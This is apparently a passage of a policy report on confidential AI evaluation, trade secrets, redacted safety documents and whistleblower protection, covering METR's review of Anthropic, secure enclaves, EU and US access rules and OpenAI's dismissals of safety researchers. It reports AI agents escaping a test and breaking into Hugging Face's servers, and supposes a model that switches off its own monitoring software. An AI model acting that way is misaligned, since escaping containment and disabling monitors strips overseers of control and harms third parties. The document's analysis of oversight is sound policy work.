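METR could also compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version described AI's acceleration of research as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2", according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed low catastrophic risks, but thought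 they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Nobody could have found this discrepancy by reading the public version, so it is good evidence that confidential access can correct the public record. The access led to a correction because METR could publish its disagreement, which Anthropic could have blocked under the terms of the October review.

### Testing a model without seeing it

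In principle, an evaluator can test a secret model with secret questions in a secure enclave, a protected area of a chip designed so that even the computer's owner cannot read its contents. First, both sides inspect the test program. The chip then produces a signed statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program it is running. The developer sends in the encrypted weights, and the evaluator the encrypted questions. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test and releases only the score.

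Enclaves are the most practical of these methods. In early tests on Nvidia's H100 chip, they usually slowed language models by less than 10%. OpenMined, a non-profit, has tried them with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, using the old public model GPT-2 as a stand-in for a secret one. A frontier model needs many chips working together, which makes the set-up more complicated.

An enclave's security depends on its chip. In October 2025, university researchers showed that a device costing less than $1,000, attached to a server's memory, could extract the keys that some Intel and AMD enclaves use to sign attestations. The attack requires physical access, which a developer has if the test runs in its own data centre, so a neutral site would help. Enclaves also work best for fixed tests, but good evaluators often change their questions after seeing the first answers.

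With a cryptographic proof, a developer can show which weights produced an answer without revealing the weights or requiring anyone to trust a chip. The developer first publishes a fingerprint of the weights, then proves that the answer came from the weights with that fingerprint. This would stop a developer from submitting one version for testing and releasing another. In 2024, a system called zkLLM took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights. At 15 minutes each, proofs for 1,000 runs would take more than ten days on one machine, and frontier models are much larger. The proofs also don't show whether the test questions were any good.

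Other methods compute directly on encrypted data, so the developer never sees the questions and the evaluator never sees the weights. A 2023 system took about five minutes to produce each token, or fragment of a word, with a 7-billion-weight model, so a 400-token answer would have taken about 33 hours. These methods have probably become faster since, but they would have to speed up enormously before anyone could test a frontier model this way.

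Auditors may also want to check how a company trained a model. This is difficult because computers round numbers, so the order of a sum can affect the result. If a machine keeps only three significant figures, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it there. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Different hardware can add numbers in a different order, so an auditor who repeats the training on it will get slightly different weights and can't easily tell whether rounding or tampering caused the difference.

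*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) made the training of a small model exactly reproducible by fixing the order of every calculation. Anyone can repeat a single training step on an ordinary computer and get the same result, and many volunteers could cover the whole run between them. But the project published all the training data, the code and regular snapshots of the weights, which a frontier developer would refuse to do.

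A developer could let an auditor under an NDA repeat randomly chosen steps on its premises. That would catch widespread cheating but not a small change, since an auditor who repeated 1% of the steps would have a 99% chance of missing a single altered one.

### The European Commission's powers

The EU has taken some decisions about access away from developers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and information from a developer. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

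The Act lets the Commission request access through the model's interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That wording looks broad enough to cover fine-tuning and perhaps weights, though no court has ruled on it. The Commission can also order a developer to reduce a risk, and it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer, including for refusing access, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

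A developer can't refuse access simply because the information is a trade secret, but the Act requires everyone who applies it to protect trade secrets. Officials may request only the data they strictly need to assess the risk, must keep it secure, and must delete it when they no longer need it. The duty to protect trade secrets is subject to the exceptions in the Trade Secrets Directive, which include revealing misconduct in the public interest.

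The Commission has a great advantage over METR, because a company that dislikes its findings can't end the relationship. But the public may not learn much more. Citizens can ask for EU documents, but the Commission can withhold them to protect commercial interests unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The Commission also needs staff who can interpret the information it receives, and computers secure enough to hold it. If it ever needs to examine model weights, it would be wise to do so at the developer's site.

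### The undisclosed US arrangement

The US government tests frontier models before release under a voluntary framework that it has decided not to publish. According to Semafor, the White House discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic and asks developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. The framework focuses on cybersecurity. Politico's sources said it would cover only American developers' top products and exempt cheaper ones.

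In *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) lists what the public won't learn about the framework, including the companies involved, the criteria for judging a model, and the "trusted partners" who get early access. Londoño argues that this secrecy defeats the purpose of testing, which is to give people a reason to trust the models. Outsiders could suspect favouritism when a model passes and political punishment when one fails. Londoño accepts that the government should hide details that would help someone carry out a cyberattack, but sees no reason to hide the definition of a covered model.

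A Semafor columnist agrees that secret tests for drugs or cars would inspire little confidence, but thinks there is not much to hide yet with AI because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe. The columnist sees the framework's real purpose as giving the government a head start in understanding new models. That understanding could help with both cyberattack and defence, so the government would want to keep it private anyway.

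This is a reasonable argument for hiding what a test reveals about a new model's hacking abilities, but a weaker one for hiding the criteria, because immature tests benefit most from outside criticism. If the government worries that companies would train their models to pass a published test, it could publish the topics and the standard for passing without the questions.

Trade secret law explains little of this secrecy. A federal statute makes it a crime for officials to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority, and freedom of information law lets agencies withhold them. These rules protect the developers' information but leave the government free to publish its own criteria and a short verdict on each model.

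### Can confidential review replace public scrutiny?

The same question came up in the British Parliament in November, when Liam Byrne, who chairs a House of Commons committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR assessment. Anthropic refused on December 4 in a letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), citing commercial sensitivity and the risk of accelerating other developers. White, who runs Anthropic's British and Irish business, accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work".

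Byrne wrote back the same day and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) argued that a case against publication does not rule out private disclosure to a committee. This is generally true under trade secret law, but a parliamentary committee is an unusual recipient because parliamentary privilege would probably prevent Anthropic from suing if members published the report. In 2018, another Commons committee published internal Facebook emails that a California court had sealed. Anthropic would have to rely on the committee's promise of confidentiality, which it could reasonably consider riskier than an NDA. It could reduce the risk by letting members read the report in a secure room without keeping a copy.

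Mowshowitz supports a similar step in the United States, where Congress could subpoena the full report. Its members could then see the evidence, but few could judge it without expert help.

Confidential review works well in finance because auditors check a company's accounts against public standards. Investors don't need to see every invoice if they know what the auditor looked for. AI evaluators have no such standards. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to rely on outsiders to "verify" safety claims when nobody has settled how to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on judgments they can't inspect.

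METR's account of the Anthropic evidence supports Cotra. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to put it together. A trusted outsider could check a simple measurement and report the number, but when experts can disagree about the same data, other experts need to see it too. So confidential review can replace public scrutiny for narrow factual questions, such as whether a company ran a test it promised to run, but not yet for judgments about how dangerous its models are.

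A second evaluator could review the same evidence under the same duty of confidence and publish whether it agrees. That would expose some errors without disclosing the evidence to competitors, though both evaluators might depend on the developer's goodwill. Anthropic already works with the non-profit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, so getting a second opinion on the most important findings should not be hard.

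Access agreements could also set an end date for redactions. If rivals usually catch up within six months, evidence that could help them in November may be of little use to them a year later, but researchers could still use it to judge whether METR interpreted it correctly. Anthropic published its pretraining loss curve and an upper limit on most of its models' training compute only a month after METR's assessment, so it does not treat all such information as permanently secret. An agreement could require the redacted passages to be published after 12 months unless the developer explains, for each one, what a competitor would still gain from it. That would be too late to affect decisions about the models the evidence describes, but it would show how far to trust the evaluator next time.

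## Reporting a danger from inside a company

Outside evaluators depend on what a developer shows them, so an employee may be the only person able to report a danger. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Months earlier, two employees had reportedly told executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to be quick to keep releases on schedule. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) takes this account from a letter by members of Congress, who cited The New York Times.

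If either employee had sent test logs to someone outside the company, OpenAI might have fired the employee, sued for misappropriation of trade secrets, or sued for breach of a confidentiality agreement. The main federal protection covers only the trade secret claim.

### The federal immunity

The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives whistleblowers who meet the conditions in 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b) immunity from civil and criminal liability under all federal and state trade secret laws.

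The recipient must be a federal, state or local government official, or an attorney. The attorney can be the employee's own, so employees can get legal advice before deciding whether to report. The disclosure may reach an official "directly or indirectly", which suggests that someone else can pass it on, but it is unclear how broadly a court would interpret those words.

The employee must make the disclosure in confidence, so an employee who copied a journalist into the email would lose the immunity. An employee can also put the secret in a court filing if the filing is under seal, meaning the public can't read it.

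The disclosure must be made solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The employee doesn't have to be right about the violation. But a company could use the word "solely" to challenge a disclosure by an employee who was also, say, in a dispute over pay.

If an employer's contract with an employee, contractor or consultant governs confidential information, it must either mention the immunity or refer to a policy document on reporting. An employer that leaves this out can still sue, but it can't recover legal fees or the extra damages for wilful misappropriation from a person who never got the notice.

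The immunity follows a proposal by the law professor Peter Menell. A confidential report lets officials investigate without destroying the secret, so the company loses little if the suspicion is wrong.

### Three ways to report the same problem

A researcher on a Californian developer's safety team might find that a model the company already uses internally can switch off the software that monitors it. Her evidence would be test logs and a description of the trade-secret training method that caused the problem.

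In the first case, the company has publicly stated that its tests found no such behaviour. California's SB 53 forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so she sends her evidence in confidence to the state attorney general. She meets every condition of the federal immunity, so the company can't win a trade secret claim against her even if the attorney general decides the statement was lawful.

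In the second case, the company has said nothing false and broken no rule she knows of. She sends the same documents to the same office because she thinks the model is dangerous. The secret is no more likely to leak than in the first case, but she has no immunity, because she isn't reporting a suspected violation of law. The company might not want the publicity of suing her, but she can't rely on that. She could first ask a lawyer whether the facts point to a violation. The immunity probably covers that conversation if she already suspects one, but it may not if she doesn't.

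Recent AI laws have made the second case less common. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own published safety framework, so an employee who sees the company ignore the framework can report a violation of law. A developer that sells shares may also break securities law if it misleads investors about a serious risk. But a framework can't cover a danger that nobody at the company had thought of when they wrote it.

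In the third case, the researcher goes to a journalist or an outside evaluator such as METR. She has no immunity, even if the company has clearly broken the law. She might argue that she was reporting to the government "indirectly" through METR, but that reading of the word is untested, and she would risk her savings by relying on it. A journalist who publishes the secret ends its legal protection, which is a fair reason to treat this case more strictly.

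A journalist who publishes a company's leaked documents may face less legal risk than the employee who leaked them. In 1999, a federal judge in Michigan refused to order a website owner not to publish Ford's internal documents, because such an order would have restrained speech in advance.

Tyler Shultz, an employee of the blood-testing company Theranos, complained to New York's health regulators under a false name in 2014 and later spoke to a reporter at The Wall Street Journal. Theranos's lawyers accused him of revealing trade secrets, and his parents spent more than $400,000 on legal fees. A jury later convicted the company's founder of fraud. The 2016 immunity would probably have covered his complaint to the regulators but not his conversations with the reporter.

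### Employees who copied documents

Officials can do little with an accusation unless documents support it, but taking those documents carries its own legal risk. Under the statute, the immunity covers disclosing a secret but doesn't excuse otherwise unlawful acts, such as accessing files without authorisation.

Courts have looked mainly at how much the employee took and whether it was relevant. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics* (2011), an employee who was preparing to sue over alleged fraud against the government had copied nearly 11 gigabytes of company files. The Ninth Circuit held that she had breached her confidentiality agreement. It left open whether public policy can ever excuse such a breach, but said the employee would at least have to explain why she reasonably needed the documents.

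Matthew Erhart, an internal auditor at a bank in San Diego, copied files and reported suspected wrongdoing to federal regulators, and the bank sued him. In 2017 a judge let him argue that public policy protected what he had done, and in 2022 a jury awarded him $1.5 million in his own suit against the bank.

The federal immunity doesn't always end a case quickly. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had carried boxes of documents out of the office and given them to his lawyer. The judge refused to dismiss the suit, because the employee had not yet established the facts that would make him immune, and ordered him to return the documents. But in *Christian v. Lannett* (2018), another judge dismissed a federal trade secret claim early against a former employee who had disclosed documents to her lawyer as part of a discrimination suit.

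An AI researcher who copies only the logs of one alarming test is therefore in a much better position than one who downloads the whole project folder. A researcher would almost never need to copy the weights, since officials could ask the company for access. These cases all involved suspected lawbreaking, so a researcher can take little comfort from them if the danger she reports breaks no law.

### Immunity for reporting a lawful danger

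An employee who reports a danger that breaks no law may still have a defence under judge-made law. Sprankling quotes the *Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition*, an influential summary of American law, under which a privilege is likely for disclosures "relevant to public health or safety", or to crimes, torts and other matters of substantial public concern. Judges are supposed to consider what the information was, why the person disclosed it and how they obtained it.

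Nobody can know in advance whether the privilege applies, because a judge decides only after the disclosure, and different judges could weigh the relevant factors differently. Precedents about wrongdoing are also of limited help, because a developer with a dangerous model may have wronged nobody yet. In 1972, for example, a federal appeals court refused to punish a surveying company that had broken a promise of confidentiality to tell landowners that its client's oil well slanted under their property. The client there was taking other people's oil, so someone had already been wronged.

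Sprankling wants Congress to remove this uncertainty. Under his proposal, anyone could confidentially disclose an AI-related trade secret to a designated government official if they had reason to believe it posed a significant risk to public health or safety, even if they didn't suspect a violation of law. One of his examples is a biological weapon designed by an AI system. Knowledge of the weapon could be a trade secret, since its owner could profit by investing in companies that would make the treatments.

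One objection to such an immunity is that it would lead to mistaken reports. A researcher may see an alarming test result without knowing that another team has already fixed the problem, and "significant risk" is a vaguer standard than "violation of law". Each report also puts the secret on another computer system that hackers could attack.

A mistaken confidential report usually does much less harm than a missed danger. Suppose a mistaken report costs the developer $1 million in staff time and risk of leaks, and a correct one prevents $1 billion of harm. Immunity for such reports is then worthwhile if at least about one in a thousand is correct. These figures are invented, and they leave out the possibility that officials who receive hundreds of poor reports will stop reading them carefully. That possibility is a reason to give the designated office enough technical staff, and perhaps to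 protect only as much disclosure as the official needs to understand the risk.

Employees might also use safety as a pretext. The immunity would do little for an engineer who wants to take a training recipe to a rival, because his old employer could still sue over anything he told the rival rather than the official. The more realistic worry is that an employee who expects to be fired for poor work will file a report so that the firing looks like retaliation. Employment law already has to deal with that problem, and Sprankling's proposal would make it only slightly worse.

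In one respect his proposal is stricter than current law, which lets an employee who suspects a violation send a trade secret to any local official in the country.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Even with complete immunity from trade secret claims, an employee would still be bound by their contracts. In 2024, OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Those who didn't sign within sixty days could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign although he expected this to cost him nearly $2 million, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

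The news site Vox reported on the agreements that May. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised and said he had not known about the threat to equity. The company told former employees it would not take their equity and released most of them from their promise.

In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because many of the risks that worried them did not yet involve breaking the law. They asked companies to let staff take concerns to regulators, independent experts and the public, but accepted that companies could protect their trade secrets. Staff would be free to publish confidential information about risks only if other channels had failed.

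Whistleblowers then asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, to investigate OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024). They alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up their right to whistleblower rewards. An SEC rule forbids companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting to the SEC. In August, Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to OpenAI about the same complaint, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove its not silencing staff* (2024).

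Trade secret law explains why OpenAI had confidentiality agreements, since courts count them as reasonable measures to protect secrets, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI also made departing employees promise not to criticize the company. A former employee could break that promise by repeating criticism from a newspaper, which would reveal no secret. OpenAI later released most former staff from the promise without weakening its claim to any trade secret.

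### Protection against being fired

Most employees probably worry more about losing their jobs than about a trade secret suit, and the federal immunity doesn't stop an employer from firing anyone. Other laws do, with different limits:

| Law | Who can report | What they can report | To whom | What it protects them from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal trade secret immunity | Anyone | A suspected violation of law | Officials, attorneys, sealed court filings | Trade secret claims |
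| SB 53 (California) | Frontier developers' risk staff | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | Retaliation, and contracts that forbid the report |
| California's general whistleblower law | All employees | A violation of law | Government agencies, managers, some colleagues | Retaliation, with an exception for trade secrets |
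| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, including contractors and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act and other EU rules | Authorities, managers, sometimes the public | Retaliation, trade secret claims and contract claims |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a US bill) | Employees and contractors, current or former | A violation of federal law, a substantial and specific danger, or a security lapse | Federal authorities, Congress, managers | Retaliation |

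SB 53 protects a researcher who reports a danger to the attorney general, even if the danger breaks no law, but only if it is a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that this protection applies to California-based staff responsible for assessing or managing risk. An engineer who comes across the same danger while repairing a training run may not qualify. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports criticism that late amendments narrowed eligibility.

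Staff outside the risk team can use California's general whistleblower law if they suspect a violation. But that law doesn't apply to an employer's action against someone who violates the confidentiality of trade secrets. An engineer who sends secret documents to the attorney general might therefore be immune from a trade secret suit and still lose her job. SB 53's protections for risk staff have no such exception.

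SB 53 can't grant immunity from a federal trade secret claim, because a state can't override a federal statute. The researcher could argue that she breached no duty, because a contract can't bind her to keep a secret from the attorney general if SB 53 forbids that contract. The argument is reasonable, but she might have to be the first person to test it.

European law deals with trade secrets much more directly. Under the Whistleblower Directive, a report that contains a trade secret is lawful if the whistleblower had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach. Whistleblowers also aren't liable for how they obtained the information unless obtaining it was itself a crime. They can go public if the authorities fail to act in time, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public. A "breach" includes conduct that defeats the purpose of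 an EU rule, and the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. So the directive would probably protect a researcher who reports that her employer is ignoring a danger.

The Directive has covered the AI Act since August 2026, but only for employees whose contracts come under EU law, which excludes most people who train frontier models. Kodama and Chen also describe the EU's Code of Practice, in which signatories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google promise not to retaliate against people who report systemic risks to the authorities.

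In the United States, Grassley and five other senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. It would protect people who report a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger", and the danger would not have to threaten a minimum number of deaths. It would also protect people who report any security lapse that could let someone steal a state-of-the-art AI system. Nobody checks most trade secret owners' security until after a theft, so protecting these security reports could be one of the bill's most useful effects.

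An employee who won a retaliation case would get the job back, twice the lost pay, and compensation. No contract could waive these rights. The employee would have to show that the report contributed to the dismissal, and the employer would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the person anyway. The employer's burden matters because companies usually give another reason for the dismissal. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. The company said she had sexually discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies.

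The bill doesn't mention trade secrets, and it protects only "lawful" acts. A company could argue that disclosing a trade secret about a danger that breaks no law is itself unlawful, and that the bill therefore doesn't protect it. The bill calls an inadequate response to danger an "AI violation", but that doesn't clearly make it a violation of law under the federal immunity. Congress could fix this with one sentence extending the immunity to every report the bill protects.

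In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. A draft of a broader AI law, the Great American AI Act, also contains whistleblower protections. As of August 2026, none of these proposals had become law.

### The October 2026 dismissals

On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Mikita Balesni had worked on the same investigation, and Jasmine Wang had helped lead the company's effort to build a structured case that its models were safe.

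OpenAI said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). On October 9 it added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

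In the open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking information to the press or dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. The letter says that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents, and that board members and executives knew about the work.

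Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

Both sides accept that OpenAI had brought METR in, but they disagree about how Korbak communicated with it. Korbak says the company told him, orally and not in writing, that this was why it fired him. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. OpenAI has not publicly linked the dismissals to METR. According to the letter, OpenAI was still writing its policies during the investigation, and Korbak tried to follow them as they stood.

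Constantin also describes an allegation that OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. Disappearing messages are weak evidence either way. Many careful people use them routinely, but the setting also deletes the record that could have shown what the researchers shared.

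The public evidence therefore doesn't show which account is right. OpenAI may have details that it can't publish without exposing other confidential information, but it could still tell each researcher in writing which rule they had broken.

Whistleblower law might not protect the researchers even if their account is correct. METR and Redwood are not government bodies, so the federal immunity wouldn't ordinarily cover disclosures to them, and SB 53 doesn't list outside evaluators among the recipients it covers. OpenAI's agreement to give METR access didn't authorise employees to tell METR whatever they thought relevant. The researchers would have a stronger claim if they could show that OpenAI fired them partly for raising a catastrophic risk with their managers.

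On October 29, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three fired employees had shared, with whom, and why sharing it was grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for talking to safety groups, and set a deadline of November 13 for a reply.

Whoever is right about these three, other employees need to know what they are allowed to do. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Written rules could name the approved organisations, the information staff may share with each, and a messaging system that keeps records. Researchers could then prove that they had followed the rules, and the company could identify specific breaches. The rules would also help OpenAI show that it takes reasonable measures to protect its secrets.

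## Redacting trade secrets from required safety documents

California's SB 53 requires AI developers to publish safety documents but lets them remove trade secrets first, as do similar laws in New York and Illinois. Under all three laws, the developer decides what to remove. Only Illinois has arranged for an outsider to read the full text.

### What developers must publish

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework that describes its approach to ten topics, including how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how it secures unreleased weights. With each new frontier model it must also publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. Smaller frontier developers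 need only give basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses.

These duties apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic says most of the Claude models it released in 2026 were trained with fewer.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a replacement text in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of California's wording but requires frameworks to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic. New York has also set up more ways to enforce its law. The attorney general announced a dedicated AI unit on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), and a new state office can write further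 reporting rules.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, whose framework and audit duties start in 2028.

The EU separates what officials see from what the public sees. Under its Code of Practice, developers give their full framework and a full report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Developers publish only summaries, and only if they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined. Kodama and Chen explain that a company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies with the AI Act.

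The AI Act also requires a public summary of training data (as does California's AB 2013). The EU protects trade secrets in this summary by limiting the detail it requires, which leaves little to redact. Under the Commission's template, developers report the size of the data only in broad bands, one of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens of text. They must name large public datasets and list the web domains they scraped most, but they can describe licensed data in general terms.

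| Rule | What the developer may withhold from the public | Explanation it owes | Who sees the full text | Who can contest a redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | What it must remove to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law | The character of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as secrecy allows | Nobody automatically, but the developer must keep it for five years | The attorney general, by suing |
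| RAISE Act | The same | The same | Nobody automatically, though the state office could require developers to send in their frameworks | The attorney general, by suing |
| Illinois Act | The same | The same | An independent auditor, every year | The attorney general, by suing; the auditor can report a breach |
| EU Code of Practice | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information | None to the public | The AI Office | The Commission |
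| EU training-data summary | Whatever the template does not ask for | None | The Commission, if it asks | The Commission |

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer that fails to publish a "compliant" document, and a document with unnecessary redactions is arguably not compliant. The attorney general could probably get the full text with a subpoena, but would first need a reason to be suspicious, and the developer's explanation of the redactions may be the only clue.

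SB 53 also bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which limits what a developer can redact. A developer that published the reassuring part of a result and redacted the alarming part could break that rule, even if the whole result was a trade secret. The ban does not cover good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances.

SB 53 allows redactions only in published documents, as Andrea Martinez points out in a post for the *American University Business Law Review*. So developers presumably can't redact their summaries of the risks of using their own models internally, which they usually send to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months. The public can't request these summaries, which gives developers less reason to withhold information, although they are still summaries written by the developers.

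### One paragraph before and after redaction

Suppose a developer has drafted this paragraph for the report on a new model:

> We asked 40 volunteers with no laboratory training to plan how to produce a dangerous virus. Half used our model without its safeguards, and half used only the internet. Before the test, we trained the model further on records of 3,000 failed experiments, licensed from a contractor, because this greatly improves its advice on fixing mistakes. Experts scored the plans out of 100. The model group averaged 52 and the internet group 31. Without the extra training, the model group averaged 43. We add stronger safeguards if the gap is more than 25 points.

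The developer's strongest trade secret claim is to the extra training. A competitor could copy the idea after reading one sentence, so the developer could justify removing that sentence and the score of 43 that shows how well the idea works.

The contractor's records are harder to handle because they contain the contractor's trade secrets, and SB 53 mentions only the developer's own. Martinez suggests that a developer could say it must remove such material to comply with other laws, but it is unclear how much redaction that would excuse. The contractor may sue the developer for breach of an NDA if it removes too little, and the state may fine it if it removes too much.

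The other scores and the threshold are weak trade secrets, because a competitor gains little from learning that a group of amateurs averaged 52. The developer could still argue that the scores reveal how good its model is at biology, and nobody would test that argument unless the attorney general sued. So the published version might be:

> We asked volunteers with no laboratory training to plan how to produce a dangerous virus, with and without our model. [Testing method and scores removed to protect trade secrets.] The result was below our threshold for stronger safeguards.

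A reader would learn that the developer ran a controlled test and that the model passed, but not that it passed by only four points. With 20 people in each group, the true gap could easily be above 25 if individual scores typically varied by about 15 points. The reader also wouldn't learn that extra training had raised the gap from 12 points to 21, which may be the most important fact in the paragraph because anyone who stole the weights could do the same training.

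An even easier option for the developer is to publish just the first and last sentences of the short version and leave out the bracket, since SB 53 requires only a summary of the assessment and its results. Because this would not be a redaction, the developer would not have to explain the omission or keep the unredacted text for five years. The main limit on what it could leave out would be the ban on misleading statements.

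### Hattingh's two objections

*New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) criticised the redaction rules in draft bills from California, New York, Illinois and Michigan. It was published two weeks before California's governor signed SB 53. New York and Illinois have since enacted their bills too, and some of the changes made to the three states' bills matter to Hattingh's argument.

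Hattingh's first objection is that a valid redaction can hide a fact the public needs. In his example, competitors could reconstruct a new and efficient testing procedure if they knew its basic premise, so the developer may redact the whole procedure. This objection applies to all three enacted laws, because none makes an exception for safety-critical information. But Hattingh expected the documents to contain specific details about testing, which developers would then redact. California ended up requiring a description of the developer's approach and a few summaries, so developers can leave out many of those details without redacting anything.

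The second objection is that weak trade secret claims go untested. Almost any valuable information can be a trade secret, and usually only a court decides whether a particular item qualifies. Until then, a company does best to treat everything that might qualify as if it does.

On this point the enacted laws are mostly worse than the drafts. Hattingh wrote that every bill except California's would let the attorney general ask for the unredacted text. New York's replacement text has no such provision. In Illinois, officials can ask for the auditor's report, but only with redactions. (Another clause keeps any unredacted audit report in the state's hands out of public records requests, so the drafters apparently expected officials to hold one sometimes.)

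Illinois did keep the audits. From 2028, an auditor must check each year whether a large developer has complied with the publication rules, including the rule on redactions, and must receive unredacted versions of everything published. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. Hattingh doubted that private auditors chosen by the developer would have the interest or expertise to judge ambiguous trade secret claims. There may also be few qualified auditors. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that traditional auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack experience with formal audits.

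The developer may also stop the auditor from taking notes or making copies, and it publishes the auditor's report "with appropriate redactions". So if an auditor found that a redaction was unnecessary, the developer could redact part of the finding.

### What developers have removed so far

None of the three states requires anyone to count redactions, so there is no official total for documents published since January 2026. The safety frameworks that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published in 2025, before SB 53 applied, contained no blacked-out passages. They didn't need any, because they described policies in general terms.

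A framework written in general terms can still help outsiders check a company's conduct. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework seemed to require. OpenAI denied the accusation and said that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The group needed only the published framework and OpenAI's published account of the model. If OpenAI had redacted the relevant passage in either, the group would have had no basis for the accusation.

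The best-documented redactions are in METR's November assessment of Anthropic, which no law required. Anthropic's stated reason, that the evidence could speed up other developers, is not among the reasons SB 53 allows for redactions. To redact the same evidence from a required document, Anthropic would have to claim that it was a trade secret or that publishing it would threaten public safety. Readers would learn a little more from knowing which reason Anthropic gave.

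Careful wording can hide as much information as a redaction. The public version of Anthropic's August risk report, for example, didn't reveal that the company privately estimated that AI was speeding up its research by a factor of just under two.

This sample is small and most of the documents in it are voluntary, but it suggests that their low level of detail is a bigger problem than redactions.

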